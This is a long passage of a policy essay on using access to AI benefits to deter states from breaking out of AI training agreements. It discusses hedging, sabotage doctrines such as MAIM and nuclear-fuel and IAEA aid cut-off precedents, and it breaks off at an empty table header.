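Some benefits make a breakout more likely to succeed. With a prize of 10,000, each percentage point added to the chance of success raises the benefit needed to deter cheating by 8.1 a year. Suppose a provider offers rented computing power worth 10 a year, and this makes a breakout two percentage points more likely to succeed. The recipient now has 10 a year more to lose by cheating, but deterring it takes about 16 a year more, so the offer has made cheating more attractive.

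This result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If the prize were 1,000, the same two points would raise the requirement by only 1.6, and the offer would help. A provider should therefore be much more careful about sharing chips and know-how if it thinks its recipients expect a decisive advantage than if it thinks they want better software for their tax offices. Sharing medical tools carries less of this risk.

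Sharing know-how widely could create a further risk that a provider would miss if it checked each recipient separately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations that pass improvements to one another. The group can reach the point where progress feeds on itself even when none of its members could do so alone, and this can happen before any acceleration is visible. A provider that waited for signs of rapid progress before cutting off its recipients might therefore act too late.

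### What benefits can still do

Even if benefits can't deter the most determined state, they can reduce the number of states that try. If ten states attempt a breakout, each with an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26 per cent. If benefits persuade seven of them to comply, that chance falls to 9 per cent. But Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, so the remaining three may well include the states that matter most.

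A provider could also reward states for helping to catch others that break the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips by tracking supply chains, monitoring electricity use and drawing on national intelligence services. Many countries could help with this even if they are far from the frontier. With a prize of 10,000, help that lowered another state's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce the benefit needed to deter that state by 81 a year, and paying the helper would probably cost less. The provider can withdraw the reward if the helper stops cooperating, and the helper has no prospect of a decisive advantage to make up for losing it.

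The threat of losing benefits should also be an effective deterrent for states too far behind to win. How far behind that is depends on *decisiveness*, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model is how reliably better performance leads to victory. At a decisiveness of 1, a state half a unit behind its rival still has a 38 per cent chance of winning. At 10, its chance is below 1 per cent. With a prize of 10,000, the benefit needed to deter that state would be about 305 a year at a decisiveness of 1 and about 4 a year at 10.

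In the model, however, a state just behind the leader can improve its performance by cutting back on safety. Inspections that reveal each state's capabilities can therefore reduce competition between states that are far apart but lead states that are close to take more risks to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer overall unless the race is highly decisive.

### Threatening sabotage instead

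A rival could lower the chance of success directly by attacking the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort.

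Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival made its lead in AI insurmountable. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage anyway, and the aim is to make those threats stable enough to deter.

Sabotage avoids two of the problems with threatening to withdraw benefits. It takes effect before a state gains a decisive advantage, so it doesn't matter whether the state would miss the benefits afterward. If every leading state is vulnerable to sabotage, each also has less reason to fear that another will get ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of deterrence would slow both sides down.

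The threat of sabotage has to be reliable, though. If sabotage stopped nine attempts in ten, it would cut the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.03. If it stopped only half, a prize of 10,000 would still require a benefit of 120 a year. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the scheme assumes governments can spot dangerous progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people. Outsiders may not see progress that consists of better algorithms, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether governments can spot dangerous progress in time. Wildeford doubts the whole idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

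Better defences would create another danger. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rival states would be left with only the threat of missile strikes. A government would then have to risk war over evidence that might be wrong, or let its rival continue.

Sabotage and benefits can support each other, and the draft by Scher and colleagues uses both. The benefit keeps most states out of the race, and the threat of attack deters the few for which the benefit is too small. But a recipient that expects to be attacked over a false alarm has less reason to comply, as does one that expects to be cut off undeservedly. Recipients also have to declare their data centres to get the benefit, which gives their rivals a list of targets. The United States and China could each threaten the other's sites in return, but a smaller recipient would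 not have that protection.

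## How do recipients protect themselves against a cut-off?

A recipient can protect itself by *hedging*, which means taking steps to limit the harm from a cut-off while still complying with the agreement. A government might stockpile spare chips, find a second supplier, or download open models and practise running them. It might also build its own data centres, design its own chips, or employ engineers who could train a frontier model and have them work on smaller models.

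A government that has no plans to cheat may still want a hedge, because it could be cut off undeservedly. Suppose a hedge would replace 4 of the 10 a year that the recipient in the earlier example would lose in a cut-off. If the recipient put the risk of an undeserved cut-off at 10 per cent a year, it should be willing to pay up to about 19 for the hedge today, nearly two years' worth of the benefit. The hedge would be worth only about 6 if it put the yearly risk at 2 per cent, and nothing if it trusted the provider completely.

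### How hedging weakens the threat

Most hedges raise *s*, the yearly value of what the recipient has left after a cut-off, though a stockpile does so only while it lasts. Some hedges also make a breakout quicker or more likely to succeed. The table uses the same invented numbers and leaves out what each hedge costs.

| Hedge | Expected value to a complying recipient | Largest gain from breakout that the threat deters |
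|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 241 |
| A stockpile that lasts two years | 62 | 204 |
| An open model that replaces 4 of the 10 | 72 | 163 |
| Domestic chips and data centres that also replace 4, but shorten a breakout from three years to two and raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4 | 72 | 110 |
| Trained staff who replace only 1, but shorten a breakout from three years to two | 57 | 199 |

A second supplier also raises *s*, unless it joins in the cut-off.

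The open model and the domestic data centres protect the recipient equally well, but the data centres reduce deterrence by another third because they add to the recipient's latent capability. Keeping enough hospital pharmacists to check prescriptions by hand only protects against a cut-off, whereas a national laboratory that trains models just below the cap also gives the state a head start on exceeding it. Many hedges fall between these two, because the chips that run an open model can often train a new one.

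Hedging can also make the provider behave better. The United States could demand Pearl Harbor from Hawaii because the sugar planters had nowhere else to sell. A recipient with an alternative is harder to exploit, so the provider has less reason to threaten it over other disputes. If the open model in the table also halved the risk of an undeserved cut-off, the limit would recover from 163 to about 207.

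### The nuclear fuel cut-offs

Nuclear fuel is a close precedent, because the most thorough protection against a cut-off, enriching uranium at home, also brings a state closer to a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need a few per cent, while weapons need around 90. A country with its own enrichment plant doesn't have to buy fuel, but it could use the same technology to make bomb material.

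In 1974 the United States was the only country selling uranium enrichment abroad on a large scale. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the contracts signed and requests pending in June covered power stations with a capacity of 364,000 megawatts. The Atomic Energy Commission could fuel at most 320,000. It stopped signing long-term contracts in mid-1974, except for reactors that President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran. It later signed contracts for 33 of the pending foreign requests. The other 45 customers got only conditional offers, which depended on American regulators allowing power stations to reuse plutonium as fuel. Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of the regulators' decision.

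The cause was a shortage, not anything the customers had done. But GAO warned that the customers were already looking for other suppliers or planning their own plants, and that the United States could lose the influence over nuclear policy it had as the dominant seller.

Brazil's contract allowed for interruptions in fuel supply. Two months after it was signed, the Americans announced that they might not be able to fuel the country's future reactors. *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020) recounts that Brazilian nationalists still called this a plot to keep the country from modernising. Officials resented the exceptions for Egypt and Israel. That November, American diplomats told them that future deliveries would depend partly on recipients' attitudes to how they used the fuel, so the shortage began to look like a way to impose conditions. An AI company that ran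 short of computing power and rationed its foreign users might cause similar suspicion.

The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978, openly made nuclear supply conditional on recipients accepting inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. It also required the US government to renegotiate existing contracts.

India was badly placed to cope with a cut-off. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to fuel the Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, for 30 years, and India was to use no other enriched uranium there. According to the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, in a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), deliveries then slowed, and India protested that a new American law couldn't change an existing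 agreement. President Carter approved two more shipments in June 1980, overruling the US nuclear regulator. The Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking the fuel, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

In April 1981 American officials suggested ending the agreement by consent. Rao told parliament that India had tested alternatives and that Tarapur "will not stop". A member read out a newspaper report of a warning that Warren Christopher, the American deputy secretary of state, had given Congress the year before. Christopher had said that if the United States withheld the fuel, India would probably consider itself free of its obligations and might then extract plutonium from the American fuel it had already used.

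In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over supplying uranium to India's Tarapur plant, as Rao told the Rajya Sabha (1982), India's upper house. The deal followed in November, according to ThePrint. *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* traces the idea to late 1979, when Washington wanted a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. The United States had in effect arranged India's second supplier, and Tarapur stayed under international inspection. But France ended the supply in 1993, and some Indian officials suspected a ploy to make India sign the NPT, as Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported.

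To avoid depending on enriched uranium, Argentina chose power reactors that run on natural uranium. These reactors need heavy water, so Argentina came to depend on foreign heavy water instead. In December 1976 Canada, one of its main suppliers, began to insist that Argentina join the NPT and accept inspections at all its nuclear sites. *Parallel Power Play* (Dunlap, 2017) describes how expensive it was to refuse. The Canadian supplier would have sold Argentina a reactor and a heavy-water plant for the price Argentina paid a German firm for a reactor alone. Argentina bought the plant separately from a Swiss company for about $1 billion, three times the original estimate. The plant opened in 1994, by which time Argentina needed far less heavy water than its planners had expected.

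### Did the cut-offs cause the enrichment programmes?

Argentina still needed enriched uranium for its research reactors. Officials at its atomic energy commission proposed a secret enrichment plant on 14 June 1978, three months after Carter signed the law, and signed the project's founding document on 2 August. The pilot plant produced its first gram of enriched uranium in February 1981. When the commission's head, Carlos Castro Madero, revealed the programme in November 1983, he called it a legitimate reaction to the American cut-off.

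The dates fit his account, but other evidence suggests that the cut-off was only part of the cause. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) notes that Argentina had long wanted a complete fuel cycle free of outside inspection. Dunlap also quotes a memo from January 1978, before the law passed, that lists the project's aims, including fuel for research reactors and a "capacity for international negotiation". Suppliers had been tightening their terms since 1974, so the project may still have been a reaction to that wider trend.

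The evidence is clearer for Brazil, which began talks with West Germany about enrichment in February 1974, months before the American suspension. In *Uranium Enrichment*, a memo to the president dated 2 April, Brazil's foreign minister, Azeredo da Silveira (1974), wrote that the government had been considering its own enrichment since 1969. He recommended West Germany as the main partner and gave several reasons, including the oil crisis, leadership in Latin America and Argentina's progress. The suspension therefore can't have started Brazil's search for enrichment technology. Patti and Spektor find that it made the search for other suppliers more urgent and strengthened those who wanted Brazil to make its own fuel.

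Later restrictions probably had a larger effect. Under American pressure, West Germany withheld the centrifuges Brazil wanted and offered an unproven enrichment method instead. Inspections attached to the deal also limited what Brazilian scientists could do with German technology. In 1978 Brazil began a parallel programme, closed to inspectors, which aimed at enrichment, a nuclear submarine and nuclear explosives. The Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s* presents the secret programme as a response to these limits, although it also credits American diplomacy with slowing Brazil down.

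Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* compares the German–Brazilian deal with cases in Iran, South Korea and Pakistan, and finds that underlying trends tended to influence decisions about making nuclear fuel more than American diplomacy did. The cut-offs seem to have made existing ambitions more urgent and easier to defend at home. A perfectly reliable American supply might have delayed the programmes, but it probably wouldn't have ended them. An AI provider should likewise expect some recipients to want their own AI industry, however well the provider treats them.

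### Latent capability as a bargaining chip

The Argentine memo's reference to negotiation suggests another reason to hedge. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* (2023) that a state can use its ability to build a weapon to extract concessions. That ability has to be advanced enough to make the threat believable, but not so advanced that nobody believes the state's promise to stop. Volpe places this "sweet spot" around the ability to produce the material for a bomb.

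Brazil discovered some of this leverage in 1974, when American officials learned of its talks with West Germany and hurried to promise that they would find fuel somehow. Brazil then pressed them for enrichment technology too, but didn't get it, and the Americans never managed to guarantee the fuel. Argentina tried a direct trade in November 1977, when Castro Madero offered to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America if the United States sold Argentina heavy water.

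On this view, a hedge is useful even if the provider never cuts off the benefit, because it gives the provider a reason to keep supplying it. Judging by Spaniel's model, a recipient loses this protection if it gives up its ability to build.

However, latent capability can frighten a rival into attacking first. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025. Milder consequences are more common. The CIA expected Argentina's plant to damage its relations with nuclear suppliers, and reported that some officials in Brazil and Chile were using it to argue for more uninspected research of their own. Argentina never decided to build a weapon, according to *Perspectives on the Evolving Nuclear Order*, but its neighbours could not know that in 1983.

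An AI recipient would find Volpe's sweet spot harder to locate, because a state with a large data centre may be a month or several years from building a dangerous model, depending on what its engineers know. Its rivals might see a breakout in what it considers a modest bargaining chip.

### How states have hedged against losing AI

Fear of a remote shut-off has already affected the trade in chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or disabled from abroad. That spring, American legislators had proposed location checks for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. Chinese authorities then reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, but they also wanted those companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been the main reason.

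In Europe, the concern was about losing access to software. The United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, but had never suspended its services to the court itself. Other customers cared less about who had disconnected him than about the discovery that it could happen. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

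That April, before the report about Khan, Microsoft had tried to reassure European customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, discusses Microsoft's promise to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Microsoft also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A lawsuit might delay a cut-off, but customers would still lose the service if the order took effect before the court ruled.

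On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners using two of its newest models, and the company suspended both models for everyone. No customer had broken a promise of restraint. RUSI concludes that allies can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government chooses, and expects other countries to rely more on open models and to push harder for "AI sovereignty", or control over their own AI.

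That push had already begun. By November 2025 the European Union had a programme of public "AI Factories" and planned five "Gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model for Latin America, in February 2026. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open Chinese model.

RUSI mentions two newer plans in its account of the cut-off. One is the EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes an open-source strategy and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission had announced in April 2025 that it intended to propose such a law, so the cut-off can't have prompted the idea. The other is a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, that intends to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doesn't attribute this project to the cut-off, and a group of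 that size would probably have needed more than a few days to form. As with Brazil's enrichment plans, the cut-off seems to have strengthened the case for something governments already wanted. A government that moved money or changed supplier because of the cut-off would be better evidence of its effect.

These plans may not offer much protection. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between "dependency" on American or Chinese models and the "weakness" of going without them. Abecassis and colleagues think open models reduce the dependency but don't remove it, because licences can restrict military use and security agencies may stop future releases. National projects would be very expensive and would probably remain behind the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the most expensive training run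 will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster used for it $20.6 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues therefore want mid-sized countries to pool their chips, researchers and data and build frontier models together. This would raise *s* more than any other hedge, but it would conflict with the agreements these benefits are meant to support. A country can't promise to stay below a training cap and also help build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues would let a state keep sixteen chips outside monitored sites, and a single Gigafactory would have thousands of times that many even before it trained anything.

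### Should an agreement allow hedging?

An agreement could ban hedges that build latent capability. In the table, a ban on domestic data centres would raise the limit from 110 to 241, but it would also lower the agreement's value to a complying recipient from 72 to 53, so fewer countries would sign. Brazil's parallel programme suggests that when suppliers restrict what a state can do in the open, the state may continue the work in places that inspectors can't visit.

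Inspectors could instead monitor the recipient's hedges. Argentina and Brazil eventually accepted this kind of monitoring. By 1995 they had ended their early weapons work and opened all their nuclear activities to inspection, but they kept their nuclear technology. An AI recipient might keep enough computing power to run open models for its hospitals and ministries, while inspectors checked that nobody used it for a large training run. If the checks restored the time and odds of a breakout to their original values, the limit would rise from 110 to 163, and the recipient would keep all its protection against a cut-off.

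A provider could also make some hedging unnecessary by helping to set up a reserve. The IAEA has kept a nuclear fuel reserve in Kazakhstan since 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to load one large reactor. A state may buy from the reserve if it can't get fuel any other way, has accepted comprehensive inspections, and has no compliance questions pending before the agency's board. Buyers don't have to give up the right to make their own fuel.

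The eligibility rule makes a reserve better than an ordinary hedge such as an open model, which is just as useful to a state that has cheated as to one that hasn't. A reserve that replaced 4 of the 10 only for complying recipients would also be worth 72 to them, but it would raise the limit to about 327, because a state that cheated would lose the reserve as well.

An AI reserve would be harder to maintain than a store of uranium. A stored model becomes outdated within months, so the provider would have to replace it regularly. Computing power can't be stored, so the reserve would need working data centres in a country that could resist pressure from the provider. It would also have to be large, because the suspension of June 2026 affected every customer at once, whereas the fuel bank is designed to supply one reactor. Someone would have to pay for servers that stood idle in most years, and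 a cautious health ministry would probably want to test them by running its hospitals on them for a day before it stopped building its own servers.

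## What happened when the IAEA cut technical cooperation?

Besides inspecting nuclear sites, the IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology. It has cut off that help to at least four states: Israel in 1981, Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, and Iran in 2007. There is no good evidence that losing it changed what any of them did.

### What the programme provides

The agency has run a technical cooperation programme since the late 1960s. Boureston and Lacey, in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, describe its work as of 2007, when more than 190 staff ran hundreds of projects a year. Some projects supply radiation therapy for cancer or use radiation to breed better crops. Others trace groundwater, survey pollution or prepare countries for nuclear power. The agency usually provides expert advice, fellowships, training courses and equipment, and members pay for most of this through voluntary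 contributions.

A state that wants help first signs an agreement to use it only for peaceful purposes and to accept safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting checks) at every facility involved. By 2007, 109 states had signed. The agency's staff, including those responsible for inspections, review each proposal, and the 35-nation Board of Governors decides. Four kinds of work count as sensitive: enrichment, reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel), making heavy water and handling plutonium. But some ordinary projects also teach skills that are useful for sensitive work. Producing radioisotopes for medicine, for example, can involve the same methods and equipment as reprocessing.

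A state can take part in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme without joining the NPT, so one that never promised to forgo nuclear weapons can apply on the same terms as one that did. The programme is therefore not strictly a reward for restraint. Boureston and Lacey think this greatly weakens the incentive to join the treaty and comply with it.

### The power to stop helping

Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report a recipient's breach of its promise to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must call on the state to remedy the breach "forthwith" and must inform all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fully remedy it "within a reasonable time", the Board may order the "curtailment or suspension of assistance being provided by the Agency or by a member" and may call for the return of materials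 and equipment.

This power is broad on paper because it covers help from individual member states as well as the agency's own. But the Statute doesn't define a "reasonable time", and the agency has no means of collecting equipment from a state that refuses to return it. Boureston and Lacey think suppliers are unlikely to recover what they have delivered.

Under Article XIX, the agency can also suspend the rights and privileges of a member that has "persistently violated" the Statute or an agreement made under it. This is harder than stopping aid, which the Board can do by a simple majority. Suspension requires a recommendation from the Board and then two thirds of the votes at the General Conference, where every member has a vote.

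### Iran, 2006 to 2007

In November 2006 the IAEA Board considered an Iranian request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak. Reactors of this type produce plutonium well suited to weapons. Boureston and Lacey put Arak's expected output at about nine kilograms a year, enough for one or two bombs. *What's One TC Project Among Friends?* (Lewis 2007) recounts that Iran had asked for help to make the reactor safer. A safer reactor would still have made plutonium, and foreign advice might have helped Iran to finish it. Diplomats reached a compromise, and the Board refused this request but approved Iran's others.

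On 23 December the Security Council went further, imposing sanctions on Iran in Resolution 1737 for continuing to enrich uranium. It also limited the IAEA's help to food, farming, medicine, safety or other humanitarian purposes, and to light-water reactors, the usual type of power reactor. Four days later the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, promised that until the Board decided, his staff would provide only help that seemed at first sight to meet these terms.

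The staff then sorted all 55 national and regional projects open to Iran, using a test described in the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007). They ruled out any help related to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. Anything else had to serve one of the permitted purposes. "Safety" meant work that could directly protect people and the environment from radiation, and "humanitarian" meant work directly related to basic human needs and welfare. If a project had several purposes, staff would screen each request for help under it.

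The table groups the projects by the main reason the agency gave for each decision.

| Decision | Projects | Reasons | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 33 | Safety (19); food, farming or humanitarian (7); medicine (6); safety and medicine (1) | Cancer drugs, fruit-fly control, safety at the Bushehr power station |
| Continue in part, after screening | 12 | Mixed purposes, or safety work that might involve heavy-water reactors | Fellowships in many fields, repair of nuclear instruments |
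| Stop | 10 | Management and planning (5); future nuclear power (3); a nuclear technology centre (1); industry (1) | Radiation treatment of cables, a forum on reactor operation |

The Board approved these decisions by consensus on 8 March 2007, according to DW's *IAEA Cuts Aid to Iran* (2007). The UN News headline *UN atomic watchdog suspends 22 technical aid projects* overstates the cut, because 12 of the 22 projects could continue in part.

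The agency did not cite a link to enrichment as its reason for stopping any of the ten projects. It stopped one on cable insulation because industry was not on the list of permitted purposes. A list like this is quick to apply, but it also blocks harmless projects. Judging projects only by their stated purpose would have let harmful ones through, since Iran had described its Arak request as a matter of safety. The separate ban on heavy-water work prevented this. For example, Iran could still join two regional projects on nuclear plant safety, but not the parts about heavy-water reactors.

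While it waited for the Board, the IAEA had put the ten projects on hold, along with three fellowships, one place on a training course and 15 purchases or shipments. The Security Council had exempted Iran's most valuable nuclear project, the Bushehr power station, which Russia had a contract to build for about a billion dollars. Stopping that project would have hurt Iran far more, but it would also have hurt Russia, which could veto any resolution.

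The cuts also showed Iran that an approval might not last long. Lewis identifies six new national projects that the Board had approved the previous November. By March, the Board had stopped two and made a third subject to screening. Lewis also notes that some Board members had wanted to know whether Iran had misused earlier help, but the agency's report doesn't address this.

Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told reporters that none of the projects was related to enrichment, which would "continue as planned". He seems to have been right on both points. ElBaradei suggested a "timeout" in which Iran would stop enriching while other countries suspended sanctions, but Iran kept enriching. The Security Council added more sanctions later that month, and Iran responded by refusing to give the agency early design information about new nuclear facilities. Iran accepted limits on enrichment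 only years later, in a deal that lifted much heavier sanctions.

### North Korea, Iraq and Israel

The Board repeatedly warned North Korea before it cut help. Between February 1993 and March 1994, it adopted five resolutions on the country's failure to cooperate with inspectors, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic*. In the fifth, it told North Korea to "immediately" allow all the inspections the agency had requested, and it had the IAEA report the matter to the Security Council. In a sixth resolution, on 10 June 1994, it suspended all help except medical projects.

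Three days later North Korea left the agency. According to the IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, the withdrawal had the same date as the diplomatic note announcing it. This was legal, because the Statute lets a member leave by written notice and sets no waiting period. North Korea still had inspection duties under the NPT, but the agency had no help left to withdraw. The Board's decision may not have been the real reason North Korea left, since it also faced the threat of UN sanctions. Still, a provider that withdraws a minor benefit risks the recipient leaving the institution that supplied it. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice, which would at least make such a sudden exit a breach.

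DW reports that before 2007 only North Korea and Iraq had lost the IAEA's technical help over suspected bomb programmes. The effect of losing aid is hard to isolate in Iraq's case, because around the same time the country was under a trade embargo, lost a war and had inspectors dismantling its weapons programme.

Israel lost its technical assistance for bombing Iraq's research reactor in June 1981, not for breaking a promise about its own reactor. After the attack, the Board recommended that the General Conference suspend the assistance and consider suspending Israel's rights as a member. The conference stopped the assistance in September and postponed the question of membership. The U.S. Department of State (1981) valued the assistance at about $145,000 in 1980.

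The Security Council had also called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under inspection. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27* noted Israel's refusal a few months after the attack, and Israel has never agreed to the inspections. A government willing to risk war to destroy a reactor was unlikely to open its own secret programme to inspectors to recover such a small sum.

### Why the cuts changed so little

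The benefits were tiny compared with what the states wanted from their nuclear programmes. In the earlier example, a benefit worth 10 a year more than the alternative deterred breakouts with gains of up to about 457. If the benefit were worth only 0.1 a year more, that limit would be about 50. The cost of the attempt alone would deter gains of up to about 46, so the threat of losing the benefit would raise the limit by only about 4.

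The agency also has the least leverage over the states most able to build a bomb. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board must consider whether a project's applicant could get the money, equipment and services elsewhere. This is a sensible way to distribute aid, but it directs help towards countries with few other sources of it, and few of those countries could start a weapons programme. Losing a radiotherapy project might be serious for a small country with one cancer hospital, but it would matter much less to a government that can build its own enrichment plant.

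In every case, the IAEA cut technical cooperation after the conduct it meant to punish. As with the American sanctions that Miller studied, this record leaves out any state that the threat deterred, but there were probably few because the benefit is small.

A cut can still be useful if it keeps the provider from helping with forbidden work, even if the recipient doesn't care about the loss. The best example is the IAEA's refusal to give Iran expert advice on the Arak reactor, which could make plutonium for bombs. The cuts of March 2007 did much less to prevent such help, because the agency had not been helping with enrichment. They mainly ruled out projects that might have built general nuclear skills.

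An AI provider would find this kind of sorting harder. The agency could approve cancer drugs and refuse help with a reactor because the two need different equipment and experts. But the same general-purpose hosted model that checks a hospital's prescriptions can write code for a forbidden training run. The provider would have to screen each request, as the agency did for mixed projects, and a large country might send millions a day. The provider could instead supply narrower systems, such as one that only reads medical scans, and keep supplying those after a breach.

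### Does nuclear help lead to weapons?

Supplying help might make weapons more likely, whether or not the threat of losing it deters states. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this statistically by comparing the technical cooperation states received from the IAEA with whether they had nuclear weapons programmes. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making fuel and handling it after use, were more likely to have a weapons programme.

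The simplest explanation is that the help provided skills that a weapons programme could use. But a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so the ambition may have caused the request. A statistical study can adjust for a country's wealth or military rivals, but not for its secret intentions. Countries with large civilian nuclear industries may also be more likely to seek such help and more able to build weapons. The finding is a reason to be careful about fuel-cycle projects, but it provides little evidence about projects such as fruit-fly control or radiotherapy.

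*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) argues that studies of this kind overlook how nuclear assistance helps to prevent proliferation. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion made the risks of assistance well known, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements. Gibbons concludes from case studies of governments' decisions that the offer of technology was effective in persuading them to join, especially the NPT. Membership strengthened inspections and made any later attempt to build weapons harder.

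Both findings could be correct. Suppose 50 states would each have a 10 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme outside the treaty, so about five would start one. An offer of technology persuades them all to join. Membership alone would lower each state's chance to 5 per cent, but the technology raises it to 7, so three or four start a programme. A researcher comparing members that received technology with similar members that didn't would correctly find that it added two percentage points to the risk of a programme. The offer would still have prevented more programmes than it caused, as long as the states would not have joined without it.

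That last condition is hard to establish, because governments had other reasons to join. In a later chapter on Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba, Gibbons treats American diplomacy as decisive. Domestic economic interests partly explain the Japanese and Egyptian decisions, and security concerns also mattered. The promise of technology was therefore probably one influence among several.

Gibbons's evidence also concerns a different bargain from the one the IAEA enforced in Iran. Suppliers could offer whole reactors, which are worth far more than fellowships and training courses, and they used the offer to persuade states to join. That doesn't show that the threat of losing the technology would keep a member from cheating later. An offer can also become less persuasive when a state has other suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* recounts that Egypt joined the NPT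 partly to get Western nuclear technology, but that the United States failed to persuade it to accept a stricter inspection agreement. Egypt has since turned to Russia and China for nuclear technology, so a Western supplier that demanded more inspections would now have to compete with less demanding ones.

### Is the help a right or a privilege?

Several developing countries objected when the Board reviewed Iran's projects. According to Boureston and Lacey, Cuba, Indonesia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela complained that other states were using the programme as a political tool. Many governments feared for their own projects if the Board could cut aid for political reasons. They still joined the consensus in March 2007 because ElBaradei had recommended the cuts, according to diplomats quoted by DW. The exemption for medicine and farming probably also helped.

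The Statute offers support both for and against cutting assistance. The agency may not attach "political, economic, military, or other conditions" to its help if they are incompatible with the Statute. Israel made a similar argument in 1981, when it told the IAEA General Conference that suspending assistance to Israel would contradict the agency's duty to encourage peaceful nuclear research and erode the principle that membership is open to all. But the Statute also requires members to fulfil their obligations in good faith so that all of them can enjoy the benefits of membership. Article XII allows the Board to stop aid after a breach, so a cut made on those grounds can hardly be incompatible with the Statute.

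A right to use nuclear technology is also different from a right to receive help with it. The German ambassador, speaking for the European Union in March 2007, accepted that states have a right to use the technology but said that nobody should help Iran with enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water. The Board has always decided on projects one at a time, treating help as a privilege. But this distinction doesn't fully answer the objectors, because the Security Council had also ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium with its own equipment, which Iran saw as taking away the right to use the technology.

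Some governments wanted stricter conditions. In papers for NPT meetings in 2004 and 2005, France and Germany discussed ending nuclear cooperation with states that left the treaty, and the United States proposed that states in breach should stop using the items they had received and return or destroy them. Boureston and Lacey would go further and have the agency consider a state's intent, including its foreign policy, military position and ideology. This might identify a dangerous applicant earlier, but it would also confirm the developing countries' complaint, since a state could lose its aid without breaking any rule.

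An AI agreement could avoid some of this dispute by listing in advance the benefits a complying state is entitled to and the breaches that would end them. A health ministry could then treat access to a medical model as a right as long as its government kept to the training cap. But the provider could no longer cut off a government merely out of distrust, and it might not accept that limit if it thought a single breakout could be catastrophic.

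## Has the threat to cut aid stopped nuclear weapons programmes?

The United States has had far more to withhold than the IAEA, which offers fellowships and equipment. In the 1980s it promised Pakistan more than $7 billion in aid and arms credits, but Pakistan built nuclear weapons anyway. South Korea and Taiwan also started weapons programmes but gave them up under American pressure. The main difference seems to be how much each state relied on the United States, and how much the United States needed that state's help with something else.

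### Three laws that tied aid to nuclear conduct

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Congress responded over the next decade with three laws, the Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments. The table takes the terms of the first two from *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023), and they include the wider penalties for a nuclear test that Congress added in 1994. The Pressler terms are shown as they stood in 1985.

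| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
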